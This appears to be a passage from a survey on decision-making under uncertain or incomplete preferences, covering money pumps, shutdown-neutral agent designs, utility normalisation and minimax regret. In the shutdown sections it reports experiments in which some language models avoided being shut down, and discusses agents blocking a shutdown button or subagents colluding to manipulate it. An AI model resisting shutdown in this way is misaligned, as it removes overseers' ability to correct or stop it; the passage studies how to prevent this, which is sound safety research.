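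The rule can fail when the proof's assumptions don't hold. For example, if B unexpectedly sells out after the exchange and only A- and an even more expensive version of A remain, the rule forbids both, so the assistant needs an exception for surprises. Thornley argues that when an agent loses out because it didn't know what was coming, its ignorance may be to blame rather than its preferences. This is a fair reply to the money pump, but a designer whose planner meets surprises every day still has to write the exception.

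The rule also covers only options the assistant has already turned down. An assistant that keeps A has not previously turned down A+, so the rule as stated doesn't obviously protect it from missing an improvement. Planning ahead does protect it. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, offers theorems against the claim that preferential gaps lead to strictly dominated strategies, using a rule on which the agent chooses between whole plans and then keeps to one. With the original offers, the assistant can keep A, take B and stop, or take B and then A-. It discards the third plan because the first is better under both functions. When the second offer is A+ instead, it discards keeping A because taking B and then A+ is better under both. In each case, it may follow either of the two remaining plans.

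### Do the gaps survive repeated choice?

Both remedies make the assistant's choice depend on more than the options in front of it. Suppose two assistants hold B and are offered A-. The one that gave up A to get B must refuse, while the one that started with B may accept. In a Markov decision process, the state would have to include the options turned down earlier, just as the machine in the two-room example needed a record of which button it had pressed. An assistant that loses this record between sessions is no longer protected against trading A for B and then B for A-.

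Wentworth raised a deeper objection in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. An agent that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it will behave from then on as if it had complete preferences favouring that plan. If so, the gaps in its preferences make no difference to its behaviour after the first moment. Participants in the debate call the general worry "trammelling", which Petersen defines as a shrinking of the set of permissible options through repeated choice.

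He replies that the set doesn't shrink. An agent that picks B from a menu of A, A+ and B might pick A+ from the same menu next time, so we can't conclude that it prefers B. In the four-plan example, an observer who watches the assistant exchange A for B and then refuse A- could explain this with a weight of 0.3 on speed, which makes B worth 7, A worth 3 and A- worth 2. But if the assistant starts afresh many times, it will sometimes keep A and sometimes take B, and it will still vary if A+ replaces A. No fixed utility function on the plans fits that pattern, because if A and B were tied, the assistant would always choose A+ over B.

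Petersen's reply works for someone who wants to know what an agent will do across many runs, but it is less reassuring to someone who, like Wentworth, is concerned with a single long run. Wentworth wanted to know whether the gaps appear in what the agent does. Petersen agreed that having several permissible plans at the outset isn't enough to make an AI system safe to switch off.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if we only want to model how an AI system behaves. But he doubts that advanced systems will be fully immune to money pumps. A weakness does harm only if someone knows about it and is willing and able to exploit it, and anyone in that position can often use fraud or threats instead. Removing every weakness takes effort and computing power that developers could put to better use. Company boards survive in competitive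 markets even though they decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences.

These points seem right for exotic money pumps, but a travel assistant could lose money to ordinary rebooking fees without anyone trying to exploit it. Its designer therefore has good reason to include Thornley's rule or a planning step. Bales also observes that *any* behaviour can be modelled as maximising expected utility if we choose the utility function freely. Knowing that an agent resembles a maximiser therefore tells us little unless we also know what it would be maximising.

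### Why a designer might want gaps

Thornley wants to deliberately leave a gap in an AI system's preferences so that it doesn't resist shutdown. He defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) restates a theorem that Thornley published in 2024. Suppose an agent doesn't care about the button for its own sake and satisfies several familiar conditions, such as transitivity. The agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward.

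An agent with complete preferences can avoid both only if it values the two prospects exactly equally, and the chance to deliver one more parcel would then make it prefer one to the other. An agent with a gap in its preferences can still lack a preference between the prospects after one of them improves slightly.

Experiments provide some evidence that the problem is real. Schlatter and colleagues, whose study Thorstad reviews, gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user's prompt included an instruction to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining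 how to shut down, or why. Such results show that resistance can arise in a system whose developers never intended it, though Thorstad concludes that they don't show that a system would resist a clear request when a catastrophe was at stake.

Thornley proposes that the agent should have preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory is a complete course of events up to shutdown. He calls this POST, for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". A delivery robot that satisfied POST would prefer delivering five parcels to delivering three before a shutdown at noon, but would have no preference between either of these and delivering twenty before a shutdown at midnight.

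Outside the laboratory, no action fixes the time of shutdown, so the agent has to choose between lotteries over trajectories of many lengths. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, report that POST and some further conditions imply a rule called Neutrality+. Suppose options X and Y both give some chance to each length in the same finite set L. Let u(X | l) be the expected utility of X given that shutdown comes after length l. The agent must choose X over Y if

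Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l), with both sums taken over every l in L

The chances of the different lengths don't appear, so the agent gains nothing by changing them. Imagine an agent that can either leave its shutdown button alone or spend a little effort to block it:

| Option | Utility if shutdown comes early | Utility if shutdown comes late | Chance of early shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 2 | 6 | 0.5 |
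| Block the button | 1 | 5 | 0.1 |

Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 4 and blocking it has 4.6, so an ordinary maximiser blocks it. Under Neutrality+ the totals are 8 and 6, so the agent leaves the button alone. The agent can still prepare for a long run. If the same effort went into a tool that raised the late utility from 6 to 9, the total would be 1 + 9 = 10, and the agent would build the tool.

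Neutrality+ is also the main answer to Wentworth's worry that the agent would commit at the start to a plan in which the button is pressed, or one in which it isn't, and then defend that plan. He pictured the agent as two subagents, one for each case, that trade with each other and sometimes agree to manipulate the button. Petersen replied that Thornley's further conditions rule this out and that a single agent with gaps needn't contain subagents, although he agreed that collusion would be a major problem for anyone who built the agent from subagents.

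### Training an agent to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, devised a way to train this pattern. They count an agent as lacking a preference between two trajectories if it chooses between them at random, so they reward random choice of length. The agent moves around a small grid, collects coins of different values, and can step on a button that delays the end of the run. It plays many rounds in the same grid without remembering the earlier ones. In round i, a coin of value c earns

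λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here k is the number of available lengths, a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the current length, m is the highest value it could have collected in a run of this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Suppose the best coin available is worth 2 in a short run and 4 in a long one. Dividing by m makes either coin worth 1 in the first round, so the longer run has no built-in advantage. If λ is 0.9 and the agent takes the long run first, another long run earns about 0.95 in the second round and a short run about 1.05. The agent would earn more by alternating, but it doesn't remember what it did, so it does best by choosing each length half the time and taking the best coin in each. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises this reward does both.

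Thornley and colleagues measure usefulness and neutrality separately. *Usefulness* is the expected share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given its chosen length. *Neutrality* is the entropy of its choice of length, −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1 for an even split between two lengths and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. Their agents, which used a simple learning method and trained in one grid at a time, learned to be both useful and neutral, and needed few more rounds than ordinarily trained agents. They published the work in a machine learning journal in December 2025.

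To test whether such agents had only memorised their grids, Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 whose designs they had not seen. Agents trained with two standard algorithms scored 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness, and 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality. A constant split of about 79 to 21 would also give a neutrality of 0.75, so their choices were still noticeably uneven. They were 11% and 18% more useful than agents trained with ordinary rewards, and Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice protected them from overfitting. A language model fine-tuned on written versions of the grids, with five answers to choose from, reached a usefulness of 1.0 and a neutrality of 0.96.

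These scores don't measure whether an agent would resist shutdown, because choosing between a short and a long run doesn't in itself require the agent to give anything up. In a later test that comes closer to measuring this, Cullen and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then gave them prompts that differed from the training prompts and let them pay to influence when shutdown occurred. The researchers report that Qwen's average probability of paying fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Before the fine-tuning, paying was Qwen's most likely answer on 59% of the prompts and Llama's on 53%. Afterwards, the figures were 1% and 0%.

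The first pair of figures matters more than the more encouraging second pair if the models sample their answers. Qwen would then still pay nearly a third of the time, whereas a fully neutral agent never would. The models have moved markedly towards the preferences that the theory requires but have not yet learned them. They were also far smaller than the leading models and were tested on written questions, and Cullen and colleagues call for larger and more realistic environments.

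Thorstad objects to how much a neutral agent gives up. In the grid with coins worth 2 and 4, an agent that only wants coins always takes the long run and gets 4, while a perfectly neutral agent averages 3. If the long run's coin were worth 100, the averages would be 100 and 51, and the loss grows without limit as that coin becomes more valuable. The neutral agent's usefulness score remains a perfect 1, because the measure compares each run only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues concede that the expected number of coins would be closer to the everyday meaning of usefulness, but an agent that maximised it would have to prefer longer runs.

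They reply that agents outside the grid face lotteries, where Neutrality+ applies and an agent no longer picks its length at random. This answers the part of the complaint about the grid's arithmetic, but not the rest. It seems that a neutral delivery robot wouldn't take even a short detour to avoid a street where vandals pull out batteries, because the detour would take extra time and its only benefit would be a later shutdown, so the robot's owner would have to protect it.

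A neutral agent might also create other AI systems that aren't neutral. *Towards shutdownable agents* argues that the agent wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide this, so people would probably notice and step in. This safeguard works only if people are monitoring the agent.

### Giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, want a robot to care about shutdown more than anything else. In their model, a person tells the robot either to shut down or to stay on. The robot should never block a shutdown the person has ordered or cause one she hasn't. Its preferences among tasks shouldn't depend on whether it shuts down, and its preferences about shutdown shouldn't depend on the task. This last condition makes its utility the sum of a shutdown part and a task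 part. They prove that such a robot can meet the first two requirements only if the shutdown part depends on the person's instruction, for example by including a bonus for obedience.

No finite bonus for obedience is large enough for every number of tasks. If obedience is worth 20 points and each booking is worth up to 6, the robot will stop when three bookings remain, because they are worth at most 18. With four left, it could gain up to 24 by carrying on, so it may disobey. An infinite bonus makes the robot useless. Infinity plus 6 is no larger than infinity plus 5, so the robot can no longer tell a good plan from a mediocre one.

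Benavoli and colleagues therefore keep the two parts separate by using a *lexicographic* utility. The robot first compares options by whether they obey the instruction, and uses the tasks only to break ties. Each option gets a pair of numbers. The first is 1 for obedience and 0 for disobedience, and the second is the score for the tasks. When the person says stop, stopping scores (1, 0) and beats four more bookings, which score (0, 24). When she says carry on, plan C at (1, 6) beats plan D at (1, 5).

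Unlike Thornley's agent, this robot can rank every pair of options, so its preferences are complete. But they violate continuity, because no amount of successful work makes up for even the smallest chance of disobedience. Bales shows that an agent of this kind will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of the outcome it ranks lowest, and will pay the same to avoid a risk of 0.01% or smaller. He doesn't count this as true exploitation, because the agent isn't certain to lose anything by paying.

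The consequences could still be serious for a working robot. If it can always make a loose wire or a misheard command slightly less likely, it will always put checking its off switch ahead of the bookings. Benavoli and colleagues recognise the general difficulty, noting that a robot that puts "do not kill" first might refuse to drive at all, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider shutdown an easier case because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for what follows, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. But having people ready to take over doesn't remove the robot's uncertainty about which of its actions might interfere with a future shutdown.

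They report no experiments with a lexicographic robot and leave open how to build one. They point out that learning the priority from people's choices is unreliable, because if the records omit what the person had ordered, the robot learns whichever answer was more common. Their model also leaves out time, so it doesn't cover a robot that gives something up today to control the button tomorrow. Neutrality+ is aimed at such sacrifices. But by itself it doesn't forbid interfering with the button when that requires no sacrifice, so Thornley has to rely on his other conditions to keep the agent from resisting.

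## Averaging over the candidate utility functions

An assistant that doesn't know whether its client cares about speed or cost can treat this like any other uncertainty. It can estimate how likely each candidate function is and book the plan with the highest average utility:

V(x) = p₁ × u₁(x) + p₂ × u₂(x) + … + pₙ × uₙ(x)

Here pᵢ is the probability that uᵢ is the client's utility function, and uᵢ(x) is the expected utility of option x under that function. This Bayesian approach represents uncertainty about preferences with probabilities and revises those probabilities as evidence comes in.

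If u1 and u2 are equally likely, plans A, B and D each average 5 and C averages 6, so the assistant books C. If it then learns that the client flew on most of her recent trips and raises its probability for u1 to 0.8, A averages 8, C 6, D 5 and B 2, so it books A, the flight. C is best when the probability of u1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. These are the same limits as for the weight on speed under E-admissibility, although that weight described a trade-off the client might accept rather than the assistant's evidence about her.

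### Why averaging isn't caution

The assistant booked C only because its average is higher than the others. The rule gives no extra weight to safety, so A, B and D tie at 5 even though D is certain to be worth 5 and A may turn out to be worth nothing.

To see why this holds in general, suppose option x leads to outcome oⱼ with probability qⱼ. We can average over the outcomes first and the candidate functions second, or the other way round:

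Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ qⱼ uᵢ(oⱼ) = Σⱼ qⱼ Σᵢ pᵢ uᵢ(oⱼ) = Σⱼ qⱼ ū(oⱼ)

The function ū is the probability-weighted average of the candidate utility functions. As long as the probabilities are fixed and the assistant can't learn anything more, it makes the same choices as a maximiser whose known utility function is ū. If the probabilities are equal, it books what it would book for a client known to give speed and cost equal weight. Uncertainty about the objective therefore doesn't make an agent cautious by itself.

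Swapping the sums in this way requires the agent's beliefs about the preferences to be independent of its beliefs about the world. *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (Houlding, 2008) gives an example where they aren't. A customer doesn't know whether she prefers carrot cake or sponge cake, and a shop sells one or the other each day. If she thinks the owner is good at guessing what his customers will like, finding carrot cake on sale is evidence that she prefers it. To value the cake, she has to use the probabilities of her preferences given that it is on sale.

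### Learning one's own tastes

The equivalence with a single function also fails when the agent can learn between one choice and the next. In the 1970s, Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot built a theory on this observation and called it adaptive utility. In their theory, the agent is unsure of her own tastes, so she assigns probabilities to several utility functions and updates the probabilities after experiencing the results of her choices.

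Houlding's main example is a shopper who has eaten many apples but never a banana. If she will only ever buy one piece of fruit, she should treat the banana's average utility as if it were its known utility. If she will be buying lunch for years, the banana has a further advantage, because eating it will teach her whether she likes bananas. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe such exploration as an investment whose return is information.

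The same reasoning can change what the travel assistant books. Suppose it has to arrange two similar trips, assigns u1 and u2 equal probability, and will see how satisfied the client is after the first. Plan C is worth 6 to her under either function, so booking it twice gives a total of 12, and her reaction to the first trip doesn't reveal which function is hers. Plan A is worth 5 on average, but her reaction will reveal her function. The assistant can then book her favourite plan for the second trip, which is worth 10, so the expected total is 15. It gives up 1 point on the first trip to gain 4 on the second, and this gain is called the value of information. But the client risks a first trip that is worth nothing to her, and she might prefer to answer a question instead.

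Some evidence suggests that people explore in this way. Houlding reviews a study by Erdem and Keane of laundry detergent purchases by 3,000 American households. A model in which shoppers try unfamiliar brands partly to learn about them fitted the data slightly better than one in which they always buy whatever currently looks best. The study therefore gives only modest support to adaptive utility as a description of behaviour.

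Houlding rejects some of the larger claims that Cyert and DeGroot made for the theory. They thought it could explain the Allais paradox, but this would require people to learn about their tastes merely from being offered a pair of lotteries. They also used it to explain changing fashions, but Houlding thinks fashions probably change because tastes themselves change. Adaptive utility assumes that the chooser has fixed preferences and is finding out what they are.

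*Sequential adaptive utility decision making for system failure correction* (Houlding and Coolen, 2007) extended the theory beyond shopping to engineering decisions in which nobody knows at first how bad a system failure would be. *Adaptive utility and trial aversion* (Houlding and Coolen, 2011) examined the theory's foundations and introduced trial aversion, which is similar to risk aversion.

### The scale problem

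Averaging adds points of u1 to points of u2, although the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem provides no exchange rate between them. Suppose the assistant's designer had written the cost function with numbers ten times as large:

| Plan | u1 | 10 × u2 | Average with equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| C | 6 | 60 | 33 |
| D | 5 | 50 | 27.5 |

The assistant now books the night coach. The larger numbers change none of a cost-minded client's preferences. The designer has only used different units.

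Adding a constant to u2 would not have changed the choice, because it raises every plan's average equally. Multiplying u2 by ten has the same effect on the choice as making it ten times as likely relative to u1. On the new scale, the assistant books the flight only if it is more than about 94% sure that the client cares about speed, compared with 60% on the old one. Estimating the probabilities carefully is therefore of little use if the scales are arbitrary.

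Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, examined when averaging gives sensible decisions despite this. Houlding explains that Boutilier's solution works if all candidates share the same best and worst outcomes. The designer can then give the best outcome one number under every candidate, and the worst outcome another. This suits a patient who is unsure how much she minds side effects, since a quick recovery without any is best for her however much she minds them. It doesn't suit the four plans, because the flight is the best plan under u1 and the worst under u2.

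Houlding drops this condition by asking the chooser to compare outcomes together with the tastes she would have. He might ask, for example, whether she would rather take the coach as a cost-minded person or the flight as a speed-minded one. Lotteries over such pairs can place both functions on one scale, just as lotteries over Amsterdam and Cardiff placed Bangkok. But nobody can choose her own tastes, so the questions are hypothetical and no actual choice can confirm the answers. Houlding also concedes that a person who could answer all of them would in effect already know her preferences. He therefore asks only about the best and worst outcomes under each function, which is less demanding but still hypothetical.

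### Rescaling each function by its spread

Moral philosophers have studied the scale problem most closely, because they face it whenever someone is unsure which moral theory is right. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) begin with Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows what each option would do, but not how strong her duties to distant strangers are. By default, they recommend maximising expected *choiceworthiness*, where an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a moral theory. This is the averaging rule with moral theories in place of candidate utility functions. They defend other methods for cases where the average isn't well defined, such as when a theory only ranks the options and so gives no meaningful numbers to average.

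One way to set the scale between two theories is to find a case in which they plausibly have equal stakes. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2019), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, show that the result depends heavily on which case we pick. Total utilitarianism ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the average. Suppose the two agree about the value of changes in a world with one inhabitant. In a world of billions, the stakes are then so much larger on the total view that it determines nearly every decision about population size, even for someone who finds the average view far more plausible. If we instead assume that they agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants, the average view determines nearly all of these decisions.

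Cotton-Barratt and colleagues study methods that rescale the candidate utility functions so that they all have the same spread by some measure. *Range normalisation* divides each function by the difference between its highest and lowest values. *Variance normalisation* divides it by its standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.

For the four plans, u1 has a range of 10 and a standard deviation of about 3.56, while 10 × u2 has a range of 100 and a standard deviation of about 35.6. Dividing by either measure cancels the factor of ten. If we set the lowest value in each column to 0, the averages after range normalisation are 0.6 for C and 0.5 for each of the other plans. After variance normalisation, they are about 1.68 and 1.40. The assistant books C again. The methods agree because the original columns contain the same four numbers in a different order,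 so any measure of spread has the same value for both.

The result depends on which options are on the list. Suppose a booking site adds plan E, a private jet that has to refuel on the way, which scores 9 for speed and −30 for cost. The flight beats it on both counts, so no client would want it. But it stretches the range of u2 from 10 to 40 and leaves the range of u1 at 10:

| Plan | u1, range-normalised | u2, range-normalised | Average with equal probabilities |
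|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| B | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.6875 |
| E | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |

The assistant switches from C to the flight. The price gap between the flight and the coach is small compared with the price of the jet, so cost now counts for less. Variance normalisation leads to the same switch. An airline that knew how the assistant worked could sell more seats by listing absurdly expensive alternatives.

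*Intertheoretic utility comparison* shows that any normalisation that never leads to a dominated choice, and doesn't let one function decide everything, must sometimes be sensitive to irrelevant options. Under any such normalisation, people must also sometimes be able to gain by misreporting their utilities, which matters when the candidate functions come from different members of a group.

Rescaling separately for each menu can produce circular choices. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove this with an example of three theories, which also works with hotels. Suppose the assistant gives probability 0.4 to a function that ranks the park hotel above the station hotel and the station hotel above the harbour hotel. It gives 0.3 to the order harbour, park, station, and 0.3 to the order station, harbour, park. When only two hotels are available, normalisation gives 1 to the hotel each function prefers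 and 0 to the other, so the hotel preferred by functions with more total probability wins. Station beats harbour by 0.7 to 0.3, park beats station by 0.7 to 0.3, and harbour beats park by 0.6 to 0.4, so a booking desk could use a money pump on the assistant.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to measure each function's spread across all the choices the agent might face, weighted by how likely each choice was before the agent learned anything. They call this a *broad* method, as opposed to a *narrow* one that uses only the current menu. Under a broad method, adding a private jet to today's menu doesn't change the scale. A broad method can also let some choices matter more under one function than under another. If every train on a route takes about three hours but fares differ by £200, a narrow method would give a five-minute difference in journey time as much weight as the £200.

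The drawback is that an agent has to know roughly how an option compares with all the options it might ever face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this because they want a standard of correct choice rather than a procedure people can follow. A planner does need a procedure, but a travel assistant could make this comparison more easily than a moral philosopher, by evaluating both utility functions on a year of past itineraries.

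### Range or variance?

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge these methods by a principle of *equal say*, under which equally probable theories should have equal influence over the agent's decisions. They argue that range normalisation fails badly by this standard. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1% confident in a theory that forbids all lies. Under her utilitarianism, the best possible result is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her family by lying.

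Saving a few lives covers less than a billionth of the utilitarian range, while the lie covers the whole range of the absolutist theory, which sorts options into permitted and forbidden with almost nothing in between. Under range normalisation, Sophie should therefore not lie, even if her confidence in absolutism were only 0.000001%. Variance normalisation reduces the absolutist theory's influence, because a function that divides its options into two large groups has a high standard deviation for its range. A travel client who cares only about arriving before a Friday meeting has a utility function of this shape, so a designer could face the same problem.

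Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give two mathematical arguments for variance. One treats a function on n options as a point in n-dimensional space. The functions that assign every option the same value form a line, and none of them can affect a decision, so we can measure a function's influence by its distance from that line. This is proportional to the standard deviation if we use straight-line distance, but to the range if we define distance as the largest difference in any one coordinate. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that straight-line distance isn't obviously right.

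The other argument, adapted from the study of voting power, is based on how much the agent's choice improves, as measured by a given theory, when the agent becomes slightly more confident in that theory. If we assume no knowledge of the agent's other beliefs, only variance normalisation makes this improvement the same for all theories. If we count only the chance of changing the choice, and not how much the change matters, the argument instead supports normalising by the average difference between pairs of options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively favour variance because it is the only method that both arguments support.

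They discuss the more basic objection that we can be unfair to people but not to theories. If the stakes are higher according to one theory, giving it equal weight misrepresents it. The objection seems even stronger for a planner with one client, whose candidate functions are only guesses about her. Suppose the agency knows that its cost-minded clients can barely afford to travel, while its speed-minded clients are merely impatient. Normalising would discard that knowledge. Normalising is easier to defend as a default for a planner that knows nothing about the stakes, or as a compromise between colleagues who have to share a booking.

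### Following the most probable candidate

A planner can avoid comparing scales by maximising whichever candidate function is most probable, because multiplying a function by ten doesn't change which plan maximises it. The planner is also consistent while its probabilities stay fixed, because it maximises a single function. The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who think comparisons between moral theories are never possible, defend this approach under the name "my favourite theory".

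Following the favourite theory also prevents an improbable candidate from determining the choice just because it assigns enormous values. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine someone who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001% to a view on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If both views value lives equally, averaging rules out lying even to save billions of people, while following her favourite theory permits it. But normalisation can also limit the influence of extreme views, so the example counts only against averaging without it.

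The approach works badly when the evidence is divided. If the assistant is 51% sure that its client cares about speed, it books the flight and accepts a 49% chance that the trip is worth nothing to her. It never considers the compromise, plan C. Similarly, if Alice thought it 51% likely that she was free to spend the £20 on dinner, she could follow her favourite theory and buy the meal, even if this was a grave wrong according to the other theory she took seriously and both theories permitted her to buy the nets.

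Acting on the most probable candidate can also make the choice depend on how finely the designer divides the candidates. Suppose the assistant assigns a 55% probability to the client caring about speed and 45% to her caring about cost, so it books the flight. The designer then replaces the speed function with two equally likely versions, one for clients who like window seats and one for clients who like the aisle. Each has a probability of 27.5%, so cost becomes the most probable candidate and the assistant books the coach. Averaging still leads to C as long as both versions give the four plans the same scores as the original speed function. The designer could group similar candidates, but would then have to decide how similar they must be.

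On the original scale, both approaches lead to the flight when the probability of u1 is above 0.6 and to the coach when it is below 0.4. Following the most probable candidate is a reasonable shortcut when one candidate is much more probable than the other and nobody can defend a common scale. When the probabilities are closer, even a rough scale seems better than ignoring the second candidate, and the designer can check how far the scale can vary without changing the choice. With equal probabilities, for example, C has the highest average as long as a point of u2 is worth between two-thirds of a point and one and a half points of u1.

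## Limiting the worst-case regret

An assistant can average over the candidate functions only if it has a probability for each, and with a new client it may have no basis for assigning one. Treating the two functions as equally likely would still be a guess. *Minimax regret* is a rule for an agent that has only a set of candidates. For each choice, the agent works out how much the client could lose under each candidate, compared with the best choice under that candidate. It then picks the choice whose largest possible loss is smallest.

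The regret of option x under a candidate u is the utility of the best available option minus the utility of x:

regret(x, u) = max over y of u(y) − u(x)

The *maximum regret* of x is its largest regret under any candidate, and the rule selects the option whose maximum regret is smallest. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, recommend it for cases where reliable probabilities over a user's possible utility functions are hard to come by. For the four plans, the numbers are:

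| Plan | Regret under u1 | Regret under u2 | Maximum regret | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The assistant books C. Whatever the client cares about, no other plan would have been more than 4 points better for her.

An older rule, *maximin*, selects the plan whose lowest utility, shown in the last column, is highest. That is also C, but the two rules can select different plans. Adding 20 to every number in the speed column changes none of the client's preferences, but the lowest utilities become 0 for A, 10 for B, 6 for C and 5 for D, so maximin switches to B. The regrets stay the same, because the best plan's score under u1 also rises by 20.

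Maximin also gives great weight to candidates under which every option is bad. Suppose a third candidate, describing a client who dreads all travel, assigns 2 to plan D and 1 to each of the others. Maximin now selects D, whose lowest score is 2. Under minimax regret the assistant still books C, because choosing C instead of D loses that client only 1 point. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes the same fault in training software agents. An adversary that picks the training levels on which the agent scores lowest tends to pick levels that nobody could solve.

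Minimax regret can favour tossing a coin. If C and D sell out, A and B each have a maximum regret of 10, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives an expected utility of 5 under either function, so the regret is 5. An agent that maximises an average never needs to randomise.

The rule also ignores partial knowledge. An assistant that is 99% sure its client cares about speed would still book C, although A averages 9.9. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, study a compromise in which the agent has several probability assignments, each with a weight between 0 and 1 for its reliability. The agent calculates an option's expected regret under each assignment, multiplies it by the weight, and chooses the option whose largest result is smallest. Suppose one assignment gives u1 a probability of 0.9 and has weight 1, while another gives it 0.5 and has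 weight 0.6. The largest result is 3 for A and 4 for C, so the assistant books A. If both weights were 1, A's figure would be 5 and the assistant would book C. With only one assignment, the method reduces to ordinary averaging.

### Regret over a sequence of choices

A planner that makes many choices in a row has too many possible policies to list in a table. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012; first presented in 2009) instead describes each policy by its *visitation frequencies*. The frequency f(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less.

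Suppose a delivery robot has one state and two actions, "drive" and "recharge", and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The frequencies of the two actions add up to 10. If the robot drives 80% of the time, the frequency is 8 for driving and 2 for recharging. If the reward is 2 for driving and −1 for recharging, the policy's value is 8 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 14. In general, the value of a policy under the reward function r is the sum of each reward times its frequency, written r·f.

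A list of frequencies is possible only if the visits to each state equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from every state, including that state. These conditions are linear equations, so a linear program can search over the frequencies directly. To recover the policy, divide f(s, a) by the total frequency for s, which gives the probability of taking action a in state s.

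The candidates are all the reward functions that satisfy some linear limits, such as "driving earns between 1 and 3". If g stands for the frequencies of a rival policy, the definitions are:

Regret of f under r = max over g of r·g − r·f

Maximum regret of f = the largest such regret over all candidates r

There are infinitely many pairs of a reward function r and a rival policy g, so Regan and Boutilier build up a short list of the ones that matter. A linear program finds the policy f with the smallest number δ such that r·g − r·f is at most δ for every pair on the list. A second program then searches all possible pairs for the one with the largest loss, r·g − r·f. If this loss is larger than δ, the planner adds the pair to the list and runs the linear program again. It stops when the loss equals δ, because f then minimises the maximum regret.

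Suppose we run the loop on the four plans, and the list begins with the pair u1 and A. Plan A loses nothing against itself, so the linear program returns A with δ = 0. The second program finds that A loses 10 against B under u2, so the pair u2 and B joins the list. The linear program now returns C with δ = 4. The second program finds no loss larger than 4, so the loop ends.

The planner can also stop early. Leaving pairs off the list can only make δ too small, while the second program gives the current policy's true maximum regret, so the gap between the two is always an upper limit on how much the planner could still reduce that regret. On 20 random problems with ten states and five actions, this gap shrank very quickly at first.

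The second program is the slow part, because it has to vary the reward function and the rival policy together. Regan and Boutilier wrote it as a mixed integer program with a yes-or-no variable for every combination of state and action, and found it feasible only for small problems. They therefore also tried allowing fractions in place of yes and no, which changed the minimax regret by well under 10% on average. On a problem with 90 states and ten actions, in which two servers share three units of computing resource, each calculation took less than three seconds. But with fractions the guarantee no longer holds, because δ is then only a lower bound and the true loss may be larger.

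Maximin takes much less computation than minimising worst-case regret. A planner can often find a maximin policy by working backwards one step at a time. Doing the same for regret would let the adversary choose a different reward function at every step, although the client has only one. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that maximin policies for uncertain rewards can always be stationary, meaning they depend only on the current state. But they may have to randomise, and the best one can depend on where the planner starts. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a single policy without randomness is best from every starting state.

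### How hard is the exact problem?

Huan Xu and Shie Mannor proved in 2009 that finding the exact minimax regret policy when rewards are uncertain is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case.

In *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, Oh and Kim (2012) address the main source of the difficulty. The rival policy that causes the largest regret is always optimal under some candidate reward function, so a planner that has all such policies can use linear programming to find the policy that minimizes the worst-case regret. A problem with five actions and 16 states could have as many as 5¹⁶ such rival policies, or about 150 billion, but random test problems had far fewer.

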